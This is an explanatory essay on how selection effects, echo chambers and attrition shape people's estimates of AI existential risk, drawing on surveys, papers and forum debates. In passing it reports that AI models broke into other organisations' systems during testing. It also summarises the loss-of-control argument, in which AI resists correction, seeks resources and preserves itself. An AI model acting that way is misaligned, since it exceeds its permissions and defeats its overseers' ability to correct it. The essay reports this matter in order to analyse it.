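# Correcting for one's own curated information diet about AI risk

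## Why the AI risk arguments a person meets are a selected sample

The debate over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size, either by escaping human control or through human misuse. Participants often sum up their view as their p(doom), the probability they give to such an outcome. Researchers, company heads, journalists and critics have written far more on the question than anyone can read, so everyone relies on a selection. Syllabuses, colleagues, news desks and ranking algorithms usually make much of that selection. People who want an accurate view have to weigh the arguments they have met and also allow for those they haven't seen.

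Two invented readers, Ruth and Owen, are equally able and equally careful. Ruth learns about AI risk through an eight-week introductory course on AI safety, then joins the forum where its former students post. One week of the course covers objections, each paired with a reply. Owen encounters the subject as a doctoral student in a machine learning department. His colleagues spend their days getting models to work, and on the social media accounts he follows, he sees the case for catastrophe mostly in screenshots with a joke above them. After a year, Ruth's p(doom) is 25% and Owen's is 1%.

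Ruth met twelve arguments for a higher estimate of AI risk and three for a lower one, weighed each fairly, and ended with a high estimate. Owen met the opposite mix and ended with a low estimate. Neither made a mistake in reasoning, but if they had started in each other's position, they would probably have reached each other's estimates. Neither has any reason to think their own starting position was more likely to lead to an accurate estimate.

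Everything Ruth reads, hears and discusses on the subject over that year is her *information diet*. The *argument pool* is all the distinct arguments that exist on the question, whether or not she has met them. A *filter* is any process that makes some of those arguments more likely to reach her than others, and the *selection probability* is the chance that an argument of a given kind gets through the filter to her. Suppose the pool holds twenty arguments that raise p(doom) and twenty that lower it. If each raising argument reaches Ruth with probability 0.6 and each lowering argument with probability 0.15, she can expect to meet twelve that raise it and three that lower it. If both probabilities were 0.15, she could expect to meet three of each, which would leave her badly informed but not biased toward either side. Real arguments overlap and differ in strength, so they can't be counted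 this neatly. The bias still comes from the difference between the two probabilities, and Ruth can't work out that difference from her own diet because it contains only the arguments that reached her.

The arguments a person meets can also be poorly presented. In their 2025 philosophy paper *There is no fresh air*, Carey and Ventham describe a reader who learns her opponents' best arguments from an article about how to rebut them. They grant that a person can present a case well without believing it, as university teachers do in their work, but they see a risk in hearing a position only from people it has not convinced. Ruth's week of objections and Owen's screenshots both carry that risk.

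### Filters people choose and filters others impose

Ruth chose some of her filters by applying for the course, joining the forum and deciding whose posts to follow. Other people imposed the rest. The organisers wrote the syllabus, and engineers wrote the algorithm that ranks the forum's front page. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen traces gaps in what people hear to both sources. People pick friends for company and then rely on them for news, but friends are too similar to them to do this well. He imagines getting his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, and learning a great deal about opera while missing his country's slide into fascism. Imposed filters are harder to correct for, because someone who doesn't know how a feed tailors its results can't adjust for it.

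Academic publishing is a filter readers don't choose, and on AI risk it favours the case for worry. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that arguments against worrying about extinction appear often in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts but hardly ever in scholarly papers, whereas the case for worry has books and journal articles behind it. A student who trusts only scholarly work will therefore meet mostly one side. Swoboda and colleagues try to correct this by reconstructing three sceptical arguments in scholarly form. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which coordinated the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. Their reconstruction may be fair, but a reader who relies on it gets the sceptics' arguments secondhand.

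The news cycle also affects which arguments a person meets. Sinha (2026) reckons in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears take over public discussion of AI about once a year. This happened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publicly resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Franzen (2026), who fears what people will do with AI more than extinction, wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that anyone going by the headlines and the social network X would think the end was imminent. Someone who first looked into AI risk that month would have met different arguments from someone who looked in a quiet month, even if they had the same friends and read the same forums.

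Filtering can be useful because there is too much to read and much of it is poor. Nguyen points out that a good filter directs attention to what is reliable. But readers make a mistake when they treat the arguments that reach them as if they were the full set.

### What the argument pool contains

Four camps supply most of the arguments, and they differ about more than the size of the risk.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, is among those who expect loss of control. Its *The Problem* (2024), revised in December 2025, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning. People cannot specify exactly what they want from a system. Whatever goal it ends up with, staying in operation and acquiring resources will help it reach that goal. A system that can improve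 its own design may quickly pass human ability, and when people notice that its goal is wrong and try to change it, it will resist and plan better than they do. The view has support well beyond MIRI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

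Another camp expects society to absorb AI at its own pace. Its founding text is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of the effects. That argument covers jobs and growth better than attacks, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a ministry to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their newsletter, which is named after the essay. For misuse, they rely on a separate case about whether new capabilities favour attackers or defenders, and about building up society's defences.

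People who put present harms first object to how the discussion is framed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, reject even the compromise of admitting the harms and looking for responsible uses. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term “artificial intelligence” refers to any coherent set of technologies. If that is right, it is unclear what a p(doom) would be a probability of.

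People who want faster AI development see falling behind as the danger. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, in a speech that Sinha quotes. The investor Marc Andreessen is among the camp's best-known advocates.

The label *concerned*, for people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe high, plainly fits MIRI. *Sceptical*, for people who put it low, loosely fits most of the others, though Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers not to mistake them for sceptics about AI itself. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) sort the debate by an earlier question, whether AI will transform society at all, and on that question many of the most worried people agree with the most enthusiastic. Kapoor and colleagues notice the same overlap between the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics. For Ruth, this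 means that "the other side" is several groups with different arguments, and reading only Andreessen could leave her unaware of the argument about how long clinical trials take.

A person could also mistake some of the arguments she does meet for evidence about the probability of catastrophe. The distraction argument, as Swoboda and colleagues state it, concludes that talk of extinction draws effort away from present harms. They doubt its premises. They find no evidence that such talk caused the surge of investment in AI, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the investment. But even if the argument were sound, it would be about what people should discuss, and would not change the probability of catastrophe.

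Some arguments reach readers without their premises. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rival scenario *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human brains to the limit of forecasting skill. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they had explicitly denied that biology sets the limit of human ability. They think that ability depends on people's mastery of tools. A reader who saw the prediction without that premise got a weaker argument than the one they made, whoever is right about forecasting.

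### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Nguyen's main contribution is to distinguish two conditions that people tend to confuse. In an *epistemic bubble*, relevant voices are missing, possibly by accident. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear outside voices but have already learned to distrust them. He defines an echo chamber as a community that trusts its members far more than it trusts outsiders, creates that gap by discrediting outsiders and inflating insiders' credentials, and requires members to share some core beliefs, including the ones that justify the gap.

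A bubble leaves out arguments and also makes agreement look like evidence. Nguyen uses Wittgenstein's example of a man who reads the same headline in several copies of one newspaper and grows surer each time. Agreement also counts for less when a person chose their company because it agreed with them. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives Coxon's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and Franzen gives a figure above 10% from Evan Hubinger. Ruth, reading both, may feel that two experts have confirmed each other. But both men worked on the same subject at Anthropic, and people who join a company's safety staff are more likely than most to hold such views already. Agreement among Owen's ten colleagues who shrug counts for less for the same reason. Such agreement should still get some weight, and Nguyen accepts that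 agreement among people who rely on one another can carry weight when they had good grounds for choosing whom to rely on.

In an echo chamber, disagreement can strengthen members' beliefs. If people on Ruth's forum have told her that machine learning researchers will call the danger science fiction because their careers depend on it, then a researcher who calls it science fiction confirms their prediction. If Owen's colleagues have told him that safety people always say the critics haven't read the arguments, the next safety person to say so confirms theirs. Nguyen calls this a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism and reports finding some version of it in every plausible real echo chamber he has come across.

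The AI debate offers many grounds for such distrust. Fisher and Severini quote Andreessen's description of the worried as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", and cite the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace techno-optimism to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed. On the concerned side, Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives" gives his listeners grounds to discount any reassurance from them. These accusations don't prove that there is an echo chamber, because accusations about motive are sometimes true. Nguyen gives the example of an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany, who was right to distrust most of what he heard. An echo chamber is distinctive because it discredits all outsiders for being outsiders,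 whatever their record.

Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. If Ruth is in a bubble, someone can hand her Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and she will read it as she reads anything else. If she is in an echo chamber, she will read it as the work of people in denial, and it may leave her surer of her views. Nguyen concludes that exposure is useless or worse in such cases and that the repair has to start with trust. His example is Derek Black, who was raised to lead a white nationalist movement and began to change his mind after a Jewish fellow student kept inviting him to dinner. One friendship is thin evidence for a method, and Nguyen says that no one yet knows how to build such trust reliably. His evidence that beliefs survive exposure comes mostly from a study of American conservative talk radio, a very different setting from a safety forum or a computer science department.

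Carey and Ventham argue that Nguyen's definition fits almost every group a person belongs to, and that people with limited time need such groups to get anything done. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* (2022) argues instead that bubbles and echo chambers are always bad for knowledge and that people should try to leave them. If Carey and Ventham are right, "you are in an echo chamber" is a poor accusation because it is true of nearly everyone. But Ruth would still need to know whether she has never come across a given source or has seen it and dismissed it.

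The same distinction affects blame. Nguyen thinks a person in a bubble usually could have looked further and was lazy not to, so Ruth and Owen may be partly to blame even though they reasoned soundly. Someone raised in an echo chamber can investigate energetically and go further wrong by doing so, because they check every source against what they already believe.

### Why outcomes do not correct the sample

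A weather forecaster with a skewed picture of the local climate soon finds out, because she can compare a few hundred forecasts with the weather that followed. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and extinction could happen only once, so there is no set of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency and no later date at which people can compare the accuracy of their forecasts. Veiga found no widely accepted estimate of when such a catastrophe might happen and no consensus on how likely it is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, guided by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous".

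Evidence does come in, but it bears on individual steps of the arguments. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The disclosures fit the loss-of-control account, though some observers replied that people had switched off some of the guardrails. Forecasts about technology can also be checked. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay forecasting the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor judge it eerily accurate on the technology but mostly wrong on its social effects, as he has conceded. Social effects are harder to forecast, and p(doom) depends on them at least as much as on the technology.

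A person needs arguments to get from such evidence to a probability of catastrophe. Fisher and Severini trace the deepest disagreements to assumptions that no engineering result settles, such as how far ahead anyone can predict technology and whether its progress keeps accelerating. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

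Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if no test can show whether a supposed expert is really an expert, and he suggests ethics and aesthetics as possible examples. AI risk is not quite a cognitive island, because an expert who keeps misjudging what next year's models can do will lose standing. But Ruth can't check her course leaders' estimates of the risk itself against results, and Owen can't check his supervisor's. They have to judge these people by their arguments, and they learned what a good argument looks like from the same information diet.

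## How believers and doubters drop out of the debate at different rates

*Attrition* is the loss of people from a debate, and it biases the debate when one side leaves faster than the other. This can happen even if everyone who remains is honest and no algorithm is involved. Ruth's course leaders heard the case for worry and stayed with the subject, while many others who heard it moved on to something else. Owen's colleagues chose to build AI systems for a living, and some people who found that work frightening presumably chose other work.

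### How attrition produces agreement

Suppose 1,000 people hear a four-step argument that AI will cause a catastrophe: companies will build AI that outperforms people at almost everything, nobody will know how to give it exactly the goals they intend, it will resist correction, and people will fail to stop it. Each listener has a 60% chance of accepting each step, and anyone who rejects a step stops listening and moves on to another subject.

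| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 |

About 130 people remain, and all of them accept the whole case. They write syllabuses and answer newcomers' questions. A newcomer who meets them finds complete agreement, although 87% of the original audience rejected the case.

The calculation assumes that people accept each step at the same rate whether or not the case is sound, but they may accept good arguments more readily than bad ones. Suppose they accept each step with probability 0.7 if the case is sound and 0.5 if it is unsound. About 240 of the thousand then stay for a sound case and about 63 for an unsound one. That difference would be useful evidence, but the newcomer can't see it because nobody records the people who heard the first step and dismissed it. The newcomer can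 see that everyone who stayed agrees, but that is true in both cases.

In practice, some doubters stay. If one in twenty of the 870 stayed to argue, about 44 doubters would remain with the 130 believers, making up a quarter of the group. Barnett, writing in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, is one such doubter. He spends a good deal of his time on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplies much of the AI safety field, pushing back against arguments for AI risk. He compares some of the reactions he has seen to the behaviour of a cult. One person's complaint can't establish how common such treatment is, but wherever it happens, it makes staying harder for doubters and not for believers.

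The people who stay in the debate also keep working on it. If each of the 130 believers spends 1,000 hours a year on the subject, and each of the 870 others once spent an hour on why they disagreed, the believers put in about 150 times as much effort in the first year alone. Before long the believers have an answer to every common objection, and hardly any doubters have examined those answers.

### The complaint that critics have not engaged

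Believers often reply that their critics have not engaged with the arguments. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, makes this charge in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). Under the heading "Ignorant of Literature," he describes commentators who seem completely unaware of AI risk research and adds that nobody can contribute usefully to a discussion without knowing what it is about.

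In the example above, the charge is true. Of the 870 people who left, 784 did so before they heard the fourth step. Among the 216 who heard every step, 60% accept the case, compared with 13% of the original audience. People who heard more of the case are more likely to accept it because those who doubted earlier steps had already left, even though the fourth step was no more persuasive than the first. Surveys in which the AI researchers who know least about safety work are also the least worried would fit this pattern, but they would be equally consistent with ignorance making people complacent.

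Whether the 784 should have listened longer depends on how the case is built. If it needs all four steps, anyone with a good reason to reject the first can reject the conclusion too, and reading more about the fourth won't change that. But if there are several separate routes to catastrophe, someone who has ruled out one still has to consider the others, and the complaint has some merit. It would be stronger if the people making it identified the step that the critic got wrong.

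Yampolskiy also defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", borrowing his terms from the study of science denialism. He argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts to ask because they are not safety researchers. That is reasonable on its own, since someone who builds image classifiers may never have thought about loss of control. But if only people who stayed in the safety field count as experts, attrition by itself would come close to guaranteeing the consensus he uses to define denial.

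Owen's colleagues can also make a version of this complaint, that the people predicting catastrophe have never trained a large model. That may be true of many of them, and training models does teach people things. But the people who have trained models for ten years are those who were comfortable enough with the work to continue.

### Sempere's essay on selection among arguments

Nuño Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (January 2023) was an early attempt to apply this worry to AI risk. Sempere, who belonged to the forecasting group Samotsvety, was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. His own was around 10%. He wrote that a small but intelligent community had spent significant time producing convincing arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds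 of task. He knew of no community that had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. He linked to a blog post on the topic by the economist Philip Trammell.

Sempere quotes a casual discussion in which his fellow forecasters compared the AI risk debate with religious apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than those defenders have full-time opponents, so even a fair-minded visitor will find the arguments tilted in its favor. Marxists and libertarians, too, may sincerely feel that they have rebutted every common objection. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is below one in a million will probably not spend years in the field arguing against it. The discussion mentions neuroscientists, machine learning engineers and policy specialists who might be "bouncing off" like this. Their reasons would probably sound weak if someone pressed them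 for an answer, but might become much more competitive if they had to spend years developing them.

The forecasters also noted, as a counterexample, that defenders of evolution had compiled large archives of replies to creationists and were right. The side that produces more arguments can therefore be right or wrong. One suggestion in the discussion was to look instead at whether people drift toward one side as they become better informed.

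That test has the same problem as the four-step example, where 60% of the best informed believed the case only because doubters had left early. It works better when people have to finish the whole case whatever they think of the beginning. A student who wants to become a doctor may have to finish a biology course even if she rejects evolution in the first week, so her view at the end is some evidence about the material. Hardly anyone has to finish a course on AI risk, and Ruth's was open only to people who applied.

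Sempere describes a further mechanism. He had seen enthusiasts remark that every newcomer has a personal reason for rejecting their theory, and that they can persuade each one, but only by talking to them individually. Suppose ten newcomers each raise a different objection, any one of which would defeat the case if it were right. After the expert replies, each objection still has a 20% chance of being right. Each newcomer considers only his own objection and concludes that the case has an 80% chance of surviving. Nobody in these conversations has reason to combine the objections, but if they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The result depends heavily on how good the replies are. If each objection had only a 2% chance of being right, the case would have an 82% chance of surviving all ten. Real objections also overlap, which weakens the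 effect.

Sempere also had personal reasons for distrust. He had attended a rationality camp for young people that he thought isolated its participants and made them too receptive to unusual ideas. He had noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to raise their estimates of AI risk, which he took as a sign of social pressure. Attrition could add to the pattern if people who find the local view unconvincing move away or never come. Sempere warned that his impressions came largely from one cluster of organisations between 2016 and 2019, and that perhaps nobody still held the views he was arguing against.

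### The replies under the essay

The fullest reply in the comments came from a member of MIRI's research communications staff, who thought selection effects were real but minor. He argued that a reader can usually overcome them with a few extra minutes on Google, because decades of public argument have made the important points on both sides available. He also pointed out that one would expect arguments for AI risk to be abundant if they were correct and people had passed them on for that reason.

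The second point is right and is consistent with the forecasters' example of evolution. But it doesn't support the MIRI view in particular. If the same imbalance would appear whether the case for that view was sound or merely had many people arguing for it, the imbalance isn't evidence for the view either.

The point about minutes of searching holds only for arguments that somebody has written down. Ruth could find a good sceptical essay this afternoon if she looked. But attrition can also leave one side with fewer written arguments to find. A neuroscientist who looked into the subject and dropped it in 2015 may have had the beginnings of a strong objection that she never wrote up, so searching won't find it.

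The MIRI employee had an answer to this too. He argued that even if ten times as much effort went into finding reasons for worry as reasons for calm, the imbalance would matter much less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth, because few arguments would be left to find. This is a fair point about diminishing returns, but it requires both sides to have done most of their searching already. He believed that doubters had perhaps put in more total effort than believers, but that their effort was shallower, the kind that goes into winning an argument at the water cooler or filling an opinion column. If so, doubters may have found the same easy arguments many times and missed the harder ones.

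Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had a similar impression. He takes AI seriously as a long-term concern, but the institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports his view that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the investment they attracted. Apart from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, he found very little writing on existential accidents, and very few sceptical experts had engaged with it fully. His account weakens both sides of the exchange, because it means there were fewer arguments for risk than Sempere's picture of a busy community suggests, and the decades of debate were less thorough than the MIRI reply assumes.

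Sempere replied that MIRI paid staff to communicate its views while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to dispute them. The employee answered that producing many arguments for a conclusion is no evidence of bias, since people who reach a conclusion honestly also argue for it. He said the process that produced the arguers is what matters. According to him, MIRI began by aiming to reach AGI as fast as possible, but Yudkowsky then changed his mind about the danger, and Peter Thiel, an early donor, withdrew within a few years because he found the organisation too gloomy.

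If that account is right, money does not explain why MIRI's founder became worried. But an organisation that reaches its view against its own interests can still go on to recruit mainly people who share that view.

A weakness of Sempere's argument is that it applies to almost every minority position. The forecasters admitted that it would have counted against scientific theories that began as contrarian ideas and were later accepted. It is a reason to distrust agreement inside the field, and so to hesitate before copying an 80% estimate from people who stayed, but not a reason to think the true figure is near zero. Some readers of the essay were already lowering the community's estimate before adopting it, which raises the separate question of how large the discount should be. Sempere himself wondered whether he had reached a point where other people's arguments could no longer change his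 mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and newsletter now provide the kind of sustained skeptical work that Sempere could not find in 2023, although they and their collaborators are still a small group.

### Attempts to count the missing people and arguments

Counting experts' conclusions is one way to check the claim of a lopsided supply. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke experts' statements about AI down into premises and conclusions. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. That ratio of about six pessimistic conclusions to five optimistic ones is far more even than the ratio of apologists to their opponents. On jobs, optimistic conclusions outnumbered pessimistic ones 66 to 36. The analysis also paired every optimistic conclusion on existential risk with every pessimistic one, then dropped 40 pairs because the same speaker had supplied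 both, which suggests that experts don't divide neatly into camps.

These numbers include only people who speak publicly about AI, so they leave out anyone who lost interest and went back to, say, neuroscience. A conclusion reached in an afternoon also counts the same as one reached over ten years. The count is good evidence that a curious reader can find optimistic experts, but weaker evidence that as much work has gone into the optimistic case as the pessimistic one.

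Some people drop out even earlier, by declining to take part. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s that asked experts when they expected high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human jobs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many doubters had reacted as he did, the survey would have made experts look more confident about AI than they were.

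To check whether doubters had stayed away, the researchers picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a conference on the theory of AI and 17 from a list of leading researchers, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three replied. The two leading researchers expected powerful AI earlier than both the average and the median of their group, and the conference participant expected it earlier than the average but later than the median. None of this supports the fear that doubters had stayed away. But 25 of the 28 did not reply, and someone who responds when pressed by personal email may differ from someone like Dreyfus, who would not. The survey also asked about dates, and a person can expect powerful AI soon without expecting a catastrophe. Even so, the method is good because it seeks the opinions of people who had left, which most discussions of attrition, including Sempere's, only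 guess at.

Audiences at talks are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Among attendees who answered both before and after, 96% agreed afterwards that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll and about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. The event explains some of that gap, but the audience already leaned toward agreement when it arrived, so its views were a poor guide to student opinion.

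Believers can also cite the same survey, in which 60% of attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Attrition alone can't explain this, since these people attended the talk and changed their minds, but it might explain some of it if newcomers who disliked the talk skipped the second questionnaire. Self-described experts were the only group in which every changed estimate went down. There were too few of them to support a conclusion, but the result is consistent with the four-step example, in which a newcomer's first impression is a poor guide to what people think after several rounds of objection and reply.

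### Worried people in AI companies and engineering departments

The same arithmetic can leave worried people underrepresented at AI companies. Suppose there are 1,000 able engineers, half of them worried about catastrophe, and four points at which they might drop out: applying to an AI company, accepting the offer, staying past the first year, and staying after an alarming incident. If an unworried engineer gets past each point with probability 0.9 and a worried one with probability 0.6, about 328 unworried engineers and 65 worried ones remain. Someone who asks the staff will find that about five in six are unworried, even though the original group was evenly split and nobody changed their mind. They may then report that the people closest to the technology see little danger.

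The numbers are invented, and companies also have the opposite effect, because their safety teams attract people who are already worried. Other teams may have hardly any such people, so what an outsider hears about the views of "insiders" depends on which team he asks.

Worried people who stay may also keep quiet. A commenter on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* described trying to talk to colleagues about large-scale risks early in his research career, at the AI lab of one of the largest technology companies. In his view, most engineers and scientists don't want to think about ethics at work and do so only as far as other people reward them for it, so good arguments achieve little. This is one person's recollection, and his group wasn't working on anything close to AGI at the time. But it suggests that engineers can drop out of the debate while keeping their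 jobs, which staff lists wouldn't show.

The MIRI employee who answered Sempere thought this was the most important selection effect. Machine learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on catastrophic risk, and outsiders defer to them. He thought these researchers also had financial reasons to say that AI isn't dangerous, and that saying so helped their standing among colleagues. But he suspected that many of them say little because they lack a strong argument. That would be a reason to discount their silence, though a doubter could say the same about worried people who stay quiet. Sempere had wanted to know what people in the industry come to believe simply from working with the best models, but found this hard to judge because many of them had already absorbed the safety community's concerns.

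Some departures from AI companies get public attention, as Coxon's from Anthropic did. His departure left one fewer worried person inside the company, but it also made a little-known researcher part of the public debate. A doubter who drifts away from AI safety seldom gets that kind of attention, because a researcher losing interest in AI risk is rarely news. The public may therefore hear more from worried people who leave AI companies than from unworried people who leave the safety field.

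One resignation can't show that worried staff leave faster than others. Showing that would require the departure rates of both groups at the same company and some idea of who turned down jobs there. Owen's department has the same gap in its records. He can ask his colleagues what they think of the risk, but they don't include the student who read the same papers, became frightened and went into medicine instead.

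## How communities share some arguments and never hear others

Once people have settled into groups, they hear mostly what others in their group know. Ruth's forum and Owen's department could be in the same city and share no members, and an argument everyone knows in one might never reach the other. To find out how separate such groups are, researchers have looked at who writes papers with whom and asked experts which ideas they know. Psychologists have also studied what happens to people's views when everyone in a discussion starts out on the same side.

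### Who writes papers with whom

AI safety and AI ethics are separate research communities. Safety researchers try to keep powerful systems under control, and many fear human extinction. Ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about hiring and policing, and some argue that talk of extinction is a distraction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how much the two communities work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same field. If authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the share would have been about half.

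Part of the difference comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write together will tend to get the same label because they share at least one paper. When they shuffled the labels at random, they found much less clustering. But shuffling also breaks the connection between an author's label and the shared paper, so this test can't show how much of the 83.1% that connection explains. The fields also overlap more than that figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors analyzed, 51% had work that matched keywords from both.

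Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research, but their results table counts authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The figure was still 86.4% with shuffled field labels, so a few well-connected people would link almost any two groups in this network, not just safety and ethics. Removing the 400 best-connected authors did separate the fields further, raising the share of ties within a field to 90.7%.

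They also measured how easily one researcher could reach another through a chain of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one ethics and one safety researcher could reach each other, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could. Ethics researchers are on average no closer to one another than to safety researchers, which doesn't fit the idea of two close-knit, separate groups.

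Co-authors spend months arguing over drafts, so a tie is a good sign that two people have heard each other's views. The lack of one is a much weaker sign that they haven't, since an ethics researcher can read every new safety paper without writing one, and Ruth could read Bender's essays every week without meeting her. Roytburg and Miller describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation, and note that ideas may still pass between the fields in ways that co-authorship doesn't capture.

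The count also provides little information about extinction in particular. The safety keywords include ordinary engineering topics, such as making models robust to unfamiliar data, so some of the "safety" authors may have no opinion on p(doom). And Owen's colleagues are probably not in the analysis, because about 94% of the papers at these conferences were about neither safety nor ethics.

### What machine learning experts know about AI safety

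Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed people like Owen's colleagues. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics and ten were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows the percentage who knew at least a little about each idea, starting with the best known.

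| Idea | Comes from | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 98% | 100% |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 67% | 70% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 59% | 56% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 57% | 74% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 42% | 37% |
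| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 37% | 30% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 23% | 20% |

The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Scalable oversight means ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

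One step in the usual argument that people could lose control of AI is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. An expert who has never come across this idea has probably not heard the full argument.

Field's abstract makes the gap look larger than it was. He writes that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The table shows that 37% knew at least a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name.

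Experts were also often unfamiliar with technical terms from their own field. Only 57% knew even a little about empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning theory that means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples. People can also know an idea without knowing the safety community's name for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. And 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

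### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field found that experts who knew more about safety ideas tended to be more worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (−0.30). A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that one rises exactly as the other falls. Among experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

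These relationships are real but modest. A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was barely correlated (0.09) with agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the best known of the four safety ideas, was only weakly correlated with each of the five beliefs Field compared it with.

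Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Low concern could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who think the danger is remote have little reason to read about it. Attrition would produce the same pattern. The safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern, since they know the terms and are worried. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the survey, so they may not be typical of safety researchers.

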